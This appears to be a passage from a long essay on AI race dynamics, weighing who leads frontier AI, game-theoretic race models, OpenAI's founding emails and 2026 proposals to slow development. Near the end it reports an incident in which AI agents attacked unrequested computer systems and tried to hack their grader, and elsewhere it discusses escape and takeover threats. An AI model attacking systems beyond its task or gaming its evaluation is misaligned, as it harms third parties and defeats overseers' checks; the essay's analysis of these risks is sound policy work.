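Researchers would also need to compare companies, because the whole industry changes quickly. Suppose a company starts describing its goal as helping people work, and over the next two years the share of its computing power devoted to products for working with people rises from 20% to 35%. If the share rose from 20% to 32% at similar companies that kept their old wording, at most three of the fifteen percentage points could be due to the new wording, and even those might be due to whatever led the company to change it.

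An experiment could test the separate effects of the stated goal and the way success is measured. Researchers could recruit 40 small teams of engineers, give them all the same model and budget, and ask them to build a customer-service system. They would tell half the teams to aim for a machine that could do everything a clerk does, and the other half to make clerks as good as possible. Within each half, they would pay bonuses to some teams for what the system achieved alone and to others for what it achieved with a clerk. If only the bonuses affected what the teams built, people who want different products should focus on benchmarks rather than mission statements. If the teams then had to sell their systems to real companies, and all the systems became alike within a year, customers would matter more than the stated goal or the bonuses.

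A stated goal would reveal the most about a company's priorities when pursuing it costs money. If OpenAI turned away paying customers to free up chips for the automated researcher, this year's revenue would not easily explain the decision, although investors might be hoping for larger profits later. Meta's slogan would face a harder test if its assistant concluded that a user would be happier spending less time on Instagram. If Meta meant what it said about people's own goals, it would let the assistant say so, and would continue to do so after advertising revenue fell.

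## When does it matter who leads?

Companies with differently worded goals often hire the same researchers and sell similar products. Many people who work on AI still think it matters a great deal who leads, because they expect the first company or country with a sufficiently powerful system to gain an advantage that nobody else can undo. Others think the leader hardly matters, but they disagree about why. Some say that no leader could control such a system, some that no lead would last, and some that any leader would do the same things with it.

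### The case that the winner decides everything

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI and then share the benefits with more and more countries. According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he expected this to isolate the coalition's worst adversaries until they preferred to "give up competing with democracies" and accept the benefits too. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the "clear advantage" phrase in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and attacks it.

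In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei explains why a temporary lead in AI could become permanent. He pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Because each generation can help design the next, the leader might keep extending its lead, which he calls a "runaway advantage". He says a country without comparable AI would be like mice at war with humans. He isn't sure that nuclear weapons would protect it, because powerful AI might find the submarines that carry them or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that AI may never be able to do these things, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

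Amodei also thinks potential leaders differ enormously. Today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and people are sometimes unwilling to be as cruel as the orders require. A government with AI-controlled drones, and AI that reads everyone's messages, wouldn't face that limit. He therefore worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, and wants democracies to stop selling it advanced chips and the tools to make them. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in producing such chips in quantity, and expects the critical period for powerful AI to fall within those years.

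Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a few months before Amodei's first essay. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He also wanted a large lead for a reason that doesn't depend on the leader's values. A country that is a year or two ahead can spend some of that time making its systems safe, while one that is two months ahead can hardly spare any. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar et al., 2024) likewise urges the United States and its allies to secure a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Jason Matheny, a co-author, heads the RAND Corporation, which Tegmark names along with Amodei as a source of the coalition strategy.

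Current Affairs, a left-wing magazine, calls Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic", and objects to giving powerful AI to a US military that had just invaded another country. But Amodei doesn't trust democracies unconditionally. He puts them second on his list of whom to worry about. The list also includes AI companies, which he finds "somewhat awkward to say" as the head of one. He says democracies should use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

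But if autocrats become more dangerous when they no longer need obedient people, so do elected leaders, and his rule doesn't solve that problem. Amodei recognizes this, and fears that a handful of people could one day operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A democracy that won the race could become less democratic by using the AI it had built, so it might differ less from its rivals just when the difference was supposed to matter most. Amodei wants new laws to prevent this, but in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If legislatures are that slow, the outcome will depend on the values of whoever is in office and whoever runs the leading company at the time.

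### If nobody can steer it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think it doesn't matter who builds superintelligence. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also its thesis. They argue that developers train a very large network until it behaves well enough, rather than programming its motives directly, and that nobody knows how to ensure it ends up with the aims they intended. A superintelligence with slightly wrong aims would pursue them too competently for people to stop it. It wouldn't carry out its builders' wishes, whether they were democrats or autocrats. Tegmark says much the same about a race between the United States and China, in which "the only winners will be machines".

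The leader's values are completely irrelevant only if success is close to impossible. Someone who gives a developer a 30% chance of steering its superintelligence should still care what the developer would do with it. A careful leader might also have a better chance than a reckless one. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that no existing developer's precautions come anywhere near what would be necessary, so even the most careful of them would fail. That reply is sound if they are right about the difficulty, but many alignment researchers think they overstate it.

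### If AI spreads like electricity

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that most important technologies had no winner in any sense that mattered. Thomas Edison got rich, but his laboratory at Menlo Park didn't become "a second Rome", and every developed country now has electricity. Benz and Ford were early with cars, and Toyota did just as well later. British and American pioneers built the first computers, yet Taiwan is now the world's center of chip manufacturing.

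Nuclear weapons were different, and Alexander thinks this is because a country either has them or doesn't. Rivals of the United States had planes only a little easier to see than its stealth bombers, but they had nothing comparable to the atomic bomb when it was built. He expects AI to be more like the bomber, since being two years behind means having a somewhat worse model. The exception would be a "fast takeoff", in which an AI passes some threshold and then improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes a vast technological advantage overnight.

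Winning would matter in that case, but Alexander says that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs also expects them to end in disaster, because nobody would have time to correct the AI's aims while it rewrote itself overnight. He accuses some people of wanting it both ways. They dismiss alignment because AI is just another technology, and then say that alignment research would be an unacceptable delay because the race is too important to lose. (He does accept one reason to race. If somebody worked out how to align AI, he would want them to get there before people who hadn't.)

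This is a good argument against that combination of views, but it leaves out a slower kind of runaway advantage. Suppose AI helps the leader do research 30% faster than its closest rival, year after year. There is no sudden leap, and the leader has plenty of time to test each model, but the gap keeps growing. That is closer to what Amodei describes. When Alexander wrote, he doubted that AI could speed up its own development very much, because computing power often limited progress. OpenAI now plans to build an automated AI researcher by 2028, so more of the industry is betting on such a speedup.

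A short lead can also have permanent effects if the leader uses it. Alexander notes that America's nuclear monopoly was brief but long enough to win the war with Japan. But leads among AI companies have so far been easy to lose. OpenAI had an enormous head start in chatbots after releasing ChatGPT in 2022, yet by April 2026 investors valued Anthropic about as highly, at $800 billion (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*).

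Alexander then makes the much more surprising claim that the winner's identity would matter little even after a fast takeoff that went well. In his view, Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared they would revolt. Alexander argues that nobody could revolt against the owner of a superintelligence, so the owner would have no reason to put anyone in camps, and that there would be so much wealth that sharing it would cost almost nothing. The winner would only have to not be a sadist, and he thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet that condition.

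Amodei starts from the same premise, that nobody could revolt, and concludes that nothing would restrain the ruler. Which of them is right depends largely on whether rulers hurt people mainly out of fear. Some do, but governments have also persecuted small minorities that posed no threat, because of what they believed or how they lived. Alexander admits that some ideologues would fail his test and says they seem far from the cutting edge of AI. That is reassuring only if the people at the cutting edge stay in charge of what they build and don't change once they have complete power.

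### If any leader would do the same

A case from early 2026 suggests how much a leader's values can matter when its rivals are close behind. Desmarais reports that Anthropic refused in February to give the US government unfettered access to its AI for military purposes. The government labeled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On February 28, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War.

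Anthropic and OpenAI gave the military different answers in the same month, so leaders don't all behave alike, though the terms OpenAI accepted may not have been the ones Anthropic rejected. Anthropic's refusal seems to have changed who supplied the military more than whether it got a capable model. The refusal may have had other effects. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and switched to Claude, which could make the next company more reluctant to accept a similar deal. If Anthropic's models had been two years ahead of everyone else's, the government would have found it much harder to go elsewhere. A leader's values probably have more influence the larger its lead is, and a company that is level with three rivals may hardly be able to act on its values.

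Amodei gives an example of that pressure from his own company. Anthropic runs a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and for some models the filter accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users. Some competitors have similar filters and others don't. He worries that companies will drop them one by one to save money, and says that no single company, including Anthropic, can solve this problem voluntarily. So even someone who thinks it is vital who leads may doubt that a good leader is enough.

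### A worked example

A simple calculation shows when the leader's identity matters more than the ability to control AI. Suppose a leader is about to build superintelligence, and let *p* be the chance that it can steer what it has built. If it can't, the result is worth 0, whoever the leader is. If it can, the result depends on what the leader wants. The expected value is *p* multiplied by the worth of success. The numbers here are invented:

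| Leader | Worth of success | Expected value if *p* = 0.3 | Expected value if *p* = 0.5 | Effect of raising *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.30 | +0.12 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.10 |

At *p* = 0.3, replacing B with A gains 0.12. Raising *p* to 0.5 gains 0.20 if A leads and 0.12 if B does. So if B leads, finding a better leader is as valuable as making AI easier to steer, but if A already leads, changing the leader gains nothing. Alexander sees the choice between the American and Chinese governments roughly this way. He doesn't think the difference between them is big enough to justify lowering the chance that people survive.

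The answer changes if C might lead, because the gap between A and C is 0.45, more than anyone could gain from the improvement in *p*. If C does lead, making AI easier to steer does harm, because C would use it to do something terrible. But if failure means that everyone dies, a negative score for C implies that C's success would be worse than extinction, which is a strong claim. Someone who expects C to set up a permanent and merciless dictatorship might accept that, but someone who expects C to be only corrupt and censorious should probably give C a low positive score. Much of the disagreement between Amodei's side and Tegmark's may be about whether any likely leader resembles C.

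The gap between two leaders is *p* times the difference in what their success is worth. If *p* is 0, as Yudkowsky and Soares more or less believe, there is no gap. If *p* rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the gap between A and B triples from 0.12 to 0.36, so progress in alignment makes it more important who leads. If a lead has only a one in ten chance of lasting, and who was first doesn't matter when it doesn't last, the gap at *p* = 0.3 falls from 0.12 to 0.012. If competition forces A and B to build the same thing, their success is worth the same and the gap disappears.

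Leaders can also differ in *p*. If A has wonderful values but is rushing and has a 15% chance of keeping control, its expected value is 0.15, less than a careful B's 0.18. The same arithmetic applies to a good leader that has to rush to stay ahead, which is one reason to study how racing affects safety.

The weakest part of the calculation is the column for the worth of success, because its values are a matter of judgment. A company deciding whether to compete will estimate the worth of its own success, and is unlikely to rate it as low as 0.6.

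### Leaders influence direction

A leader can change the direction of development for everyone, although the calculation treats the leader and the direction as separate. When ChatGPT became popular, other companies hurried to release their own chatbots. A leader could make a safety practice normal in the same way, by showing that it works and that customers will tolerate it. This would raise *p* for the leader's rivals as well as for the leader. Greg Brockman hoped for something like this in 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI should keep "the other actors honest and open via leading by example".

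A good direction is also hard to spread without a leader's support. Amodei wants an international taboo against using powerful AI for mass surveillance and propaganda. The taboo would protect hardly anyone if only countries with weak AI observed it, since the countries most capable of such surveillance would be ignoring it. OpenAI's charter made a similar argument for staying at the cutting edge. But almost any company that believes its own influence is good can use this argument to justify almost any amount of competition.

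### "Someone other than Google"

OpenAI's founders did believe that. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought "the answer is almost definitely not". In that case, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. *OpenAI Email Archives* (Habryka, 2024) collects this exchange and other emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

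Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent in AI, and that "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He has also said that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. In a 2016 email, he wrote that it would be "really bad news" if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*).

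Brockman originally hoped that OpenAI would be a neutral group, and that people would start talking about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company". But OpenAI could only counterbalance a competitor if it was nearly as strong. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and called for "a high sense of urgency". In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, said that to be "in the business of building safe AGI", OpenAI had to have the best results in the field every year, expand from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage".

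*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes these messages and others from September 2017, when the founders were negotiating control of a new for-profit company. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He wanted to appoint four of an eventual sixteen directors, and called a quarter of the influence his minimum. Sutskever and Brockman replied that Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, so they called it "a bad idea" to set up a company that would let Musk make himself a dictator. In the same email, they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgment either, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation.

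OpenAI chose which emails to publish while Musk was suing it, so the selection flatters OpenAI. The email is still notable because it applies the argument for founding OpenAI to two of OpenAI's own founders, Musk and Altman. That argument was that nobody should trust Hassabis with AGI, however decent he seems.

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. Weeks earlier, Brockman had written to him that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and that OpenAI was unwilling to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". But the email also proposed custom chips, a massive data center and growing to 900 employees by the end of 2020, from about 40 at the start of 2017. In December 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without dramatic changes at "0%. Not 1%", and wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis", according to The Tech Emails Files.

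### Better leaders or more competitors?

Musk was wrong about OpenAI's chances, and its success created new reasons for distrust. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, after disagreements about safety and how far they could trust its leaders. Musk later texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion, and called it "a bait and switch". He started xAI in March 2023. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reports OpenAI's view that he then sued partly to help xAI.

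In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public (2026) observes that this finding let the jury avoid the central questions of the case, so the trial didn't establish whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose.

The belief that "it had better be us" has produced more competitors. In Musk's account there was one dominant developer in 2015. By 2023 there were three more, each founded at least partly because its founders distrusted whoever was ahead. One reader of the *OpenAI Email Archives* blames OpenAI's founders for "dramatically heating up the race for AGI", and finds it odd that they were so afraid of Hassabis, whose values seem to be ordinary humanist ones. Hassabis says he would have preferred to build AGI slowly in something like CERN. We can't know whether he would have if OpenAI had never existed. Google might have hurried anyway to please its shareholders, or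 another company might have taken OpenAI's place.

It is harder to say whether the newcomers were better leaders. OpenAI published a charter that promised to put humanity first, and Anthropic gave up a government customer over how the military could use its models. Those are real differences from an ordinary technology company. But a newcomer only joins the race, and may lose it. Suppose B leads, *p* is 0.3, and a newcomer as good as A has a one in three chance of overtaking. That raises the expected value from 0.18 to 0.22. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and *p* falls from 0.30 to 0.24, the gain disappears. If the newcomer was wrong about itself and is no better than B, its entry brings no gain even if *p* stays the same.

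One could also judge the record by what OpenAI's founders said they feared. They worried that a single person or company would control AGI, and that developers would lose control of AI because they were rushing. They have done rather well at preventing the first, because no developer today is far enough ahead to dictate to the others. But having four developers instead of one has probably made the second danger worse, and reducing either danger tends to increase the other.

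### The ring of power

Altman returned to the first danger in April 2026, in a blog post written after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. It bounced off and nobody was hurt, according to The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. In the post, Altman admitted past mistakes and wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". The only solution he could see was to share the technology broadly, "and for no one to have the ring".

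The image comes from *The Lord of the Rings*, in which a magic ring gives its owner immense power and corrupts nearly everyone who wants it. Musk had already claimed that the ring had corrupted Altman. In *OpenAI #13*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes a TED interview in which Chris Anderson showed Altman a picture of the ring and raised Musk's claim. Anderson pointed out that the same could plausibly be true of Musk.

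Altman's remark was consistent with his court testimony a month later. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's founders felt no single person should control AGI. The remark is less consistent with his first plan for the organization. In June 2015 he proposed that a foundation use the technology "for the good of the world", and that five people decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, and himself.

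Sharing access to AI, as Altman proposes, doesn't mean sharing control of it. More than a billion people can use ChatGPT without having any say in what OpenAI trains next, what the model refuses to do, or who gets the newest version first. The heroes in Tolkien's story destroy the ring rather than share it, because they don't trust even the best of themselves to own it.

Altman does want more than access. He wrote in the same post that people must work through the democratic process, "even though it will be messy and slower than we'd like". But Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill that would have set safety standards for frontier developers. A company can honestly object to a particular bill, but if no one is to control AGI alone, someone outside OpenAI has to be able to overrule it.

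OpenAI's charter took a different approach by promising to assist a safety-conscious rival, a promise OpenAI has since dropped. Assisting a rival would have slowed the race by removing one competitor, but it would also have left more power with the remaining project. Altman's new position guards against a single owner but does nothing by itself to stop several owners from rushing.

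## What does racing do to the choices developers make?

Developers who would all prefer to be careful can still push one another into rushing. In a race, each competitor believes that being first brings a large and lasting advantage. That belief gives each of them a reason to trade some safety for speed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much safety a team would trade. In the model, when the teams know how they compare, that amount depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much the runner-up would mind losing.

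### How much safety a leader can afford

Each team in the model has a level of capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster. A team that wins with *s* = 0.7, for example, has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

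A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't require hatred. A team that thinks a safe AI would be worth 1 in its own hands and 0.6 in a rival's has an enmity of 0.4.

Suppose the leader is ahead by *d*, everyone knows it, and the leader chooses safety *s*. The runner-up then has to decide whether to overtake:

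- To win, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth about *s* − *d* to it.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up.
- It therefore overtakes if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. This matches the paper's formula.

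With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level at which the leader can stay ahead is 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.4, that level rises to 0.5. The runner-up would then have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.3 to overtake, and it would gain nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to it. But if the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.36 it would get by losing.

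| Lead | Leader's safety if enmity is 1 | If enmity is 0.4 | If enmity is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So the more the teams care about who wins, the less safe the winner is. This leaves both teams worse off by their own standards. With a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.4 to 1 cuts the value of the race from 0.5 to 0.2 for the leader and from 0.3 to 0 for the runner-up. This is true whether or not their low opinion of each other is correct.

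Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but only the runner-up's enmity appears in the calculation. A leader with excellent values has to take as many risks as one with bad values if the runner-up fears both leaders equally. Such a leader might do more for safety by reassuring its closest rival than by improving its own values further.

The table also supports those who want a large lead, such as Aschenbrenner, because a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe whatever its rivals think of it. But speeding up may not increase a team's lead, since its rivals may speed up too.

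### Teams and information

Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster. Their formula gives a 42% chance when two teams have an enmity of 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. With five teams, the chance rises to 67%, because the best two of five are usually closer in capability than two teams alone. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to 23%.

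The paper's most surprising result is that knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make disaster more likely. With the same two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and zero if neither knows either. A leader that knows a rival is just behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead. A team without this information has to weigh the slightly better chance of winning it would get from cutting precautions against the extra danger in every case where it would have won anyway.

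Before they know who is ahead, teams might also agree to be safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for a team's expected payoff at this point. If two teams are equally likely to win and have an enmity of 1, each can expect a payoff of half the winner's safety level. That is 0.1 if racing would lower safety to 0.2, but 0.5 if a binding agreement would keep it at 1, so both should sign. Once they know who is ahead, the leader still gains from an agreement, but the runner-up gets 0 whether or not it signs. The paper then adds a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. This could give the loser some reason to want the winner to succeed.

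### What the model leaves out

The model is very simple. Teams choose their safety level once, they can't make agreements, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The paper suggests several refinements, such as letting enmity differ between teams and making teams uncertain about one another's capability.

The most important assumption may be that safety always slows development. Amodei disputes a similar assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice after a few people mention it.

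If caution attracts good engineers, each unit of safety reduces capability by less. Suppose it reduces capability by only half a unit. A runner-up that is 0.2 behind would then have to cut its safety by 0.4 to catch up, so the leader could maintain twice as much safety as before. But Amodei admits that a leader also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic induces others to join a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and that its "top" is still woefully inadequate.

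Later models let developers choose repeatedly. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides development into many rounds. Safe teams pay a cost in each round and unsafe teams move faster, but only the unsafe ones bear the risk of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what two players can expect in a similar game if each is either always safe or always unsafe. An unsafe player loses everything if a disaster happens. The table gives a player's expected points at two levels of risk:

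| | Rival is always safe | Rival is always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5 |
| Always unsafe, 30% chance of disaster | 85 | 48 |
| Always unsafe, 70% chance of disaster | 36 | 20 |

When the chance of disaster is 30%, a player does better by being unsafe, whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, since both players would do better if both were safe. At 70%, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, so the decision depends on what each expects the other to do. This holds for any risk between about 52% and 92%. Above that range, a player does better by being safe, whatever the rival does.

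These thresholds depend on the points in this particular game, so they can't be used to estimate how dangerous real AI would have to be. But other models have the same pattern. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. If the danger is moderate, they may settle into either racing or pacing themselves. Patience, faster safety research and greater danger all favor pacing. But racing remains possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as AI can. And firms that would pause when slightly above the safe level will race if they are far above it, presumably because safety would take too long to catch up.

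According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain in this kind of model. Secrecy has a different effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model because the teams there couldn't make agreements. A developer that only wants to win may become more reckless when it sees a rival close behind, but one that has agreed to slow down needs to know that its rival has slowed down too.

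### Is there one race?

If developers' best choice depends on what they expect their rivals to do, talk of a race could help to start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this point in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguished the dangers of describing AI as a race, of actually racing, and of somebody winning. The description alone can do harm, because people who believe they are in a race have less patience for discussing what they want from AI.

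Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was trying to win a race to superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could create one.

Chinese policy gives him some support. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which called for take-up of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are targets for how widely people use AI, and a country could meet them without having the world's most capable model.

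Chinese companies also talk about AGI. The founder of DeepSeek has called it the company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described superintelligence as the ultimate aim. The Chinese government has wanted to lead in AI since at least 2017, when it published a plan for the country to become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

In November 2026, China's economic planning agency promised faster legislation on AI and safety standards for the whole life of a system. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. It is no longer convincing to say that Chinese officials see AI only as a tool for factories and hospitals. Officials who take the danger seriously may be more willing to make an agreement,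 but may also be more afraid of letting the United States reach AGI first.

People who see a real contest can reply that a government's published plans don't show what it would do if superintelligence seemed close. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. If China is that close while concentrating on wide use, it would soon become a serious competitor once it decided to pursue superintelligence.

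This is a good reason to prepare for a race, but a weaker reason to start one. The physicists who feared a German atomic bomb overestimated Germany's progress, but it would have been foolish to assume so in 1940. Racing against an opponent who isn't racing adds danger and may provoke the opponent to join in, while holding back against one who is racing could mean losing. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma in which each country should race whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they underestimate the harm of racing when the opponent isn't. It argues that racing increases several risks, that winning may bring less than supporters expect, and that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race.

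*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that such a race would probably leave less time and money for alignment research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and encourage secrecy that makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

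Even if China dropped out, American companies would have reasons to race one another. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, distinguishes a commercial view of AI development from a national one. It describes commercial competition as a source of progress and choice, and a protection against concentrated power.

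So there are at least three contests. Companies compete for customers, countries compete to make wide use of AI, and some companies and perhaps countries compete to build superintelligence. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, any pair of close or hostile rivals can lower safety. An American company might have a lead of 0.1 over a competitor it mildly distrusts (enmity 0.2) and a lead of 0.4 over a Chinese rival (enmity 0.8). Either rival alone would limit the company's safety to 0.5, so if it made peace with one, it would still have to worry about the other.

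### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI proposed a remedy for this problem in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first and to start assisting that rival.

The model shows why this could work. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5, and their enmity is 0.4. The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so the highest safety level it can risk is 0.25. If the second team stops competing, the nearest rival is 0.5 behind and the leader can be completely safe, even if the second team gives it no help. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend encouraging teams to merge.

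But the promise required OpenAI to accept a competitor's values as good enough when it had the most to lose by doing so. Its founders hadn't trusted Google DeepMind's leader with AGI, and two of them had doubts about Altman and Musk too. OpenAI would also have had to judge when a rival was close, and there was no agreed way to estimate a project's chance of success within two years.

By September 2026, someone could have argued that the condition was met. Brockman was welcoming reporters to the AGI era. Anthropic, which had made safety central to its identity, was "currently winning that AI race", according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). But OpenAI was close enough to Anthropic to consider itself the likely winner, and it kept competing.

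OpenAI had already left the promise out of the new principles it published in April. The charter reportedly stayed on its website, so it is unclear whether the promise still stands. Leaving it out may be more honest than including it, since a company with investors, huge computing bills and a billion users can't easily hand its work to a competitor. But OpenAI could have kept the promise without anyone else's agreement, which is an advantage over most later proposals.

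### Attempts to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a different remedy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. It gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

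He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which matters for the other two because companies that slow down together need a way to check on one another. The White House also moved that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI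 incidents.

Altman and Musk responded favorably to the essay. Karpf agrees that a race for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A company that leads the race may be sincere in proposing a slowdown and still benefit from it, since a slowdown would help preserve its lead. Amodei's plan asks governments to take part, but a company that designs the rules it will live under has an obvious conflict of interest.

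Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and limits on progress at the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would try a 14-day waiting period of its own.

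The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives its median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

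These figures assume that companies keep applying the wait as AI accelerates, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. The six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much less, a median of two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. This is probably partly because a waiting period applies again to every new model, while Anthropic delayed training once and continued its other research.

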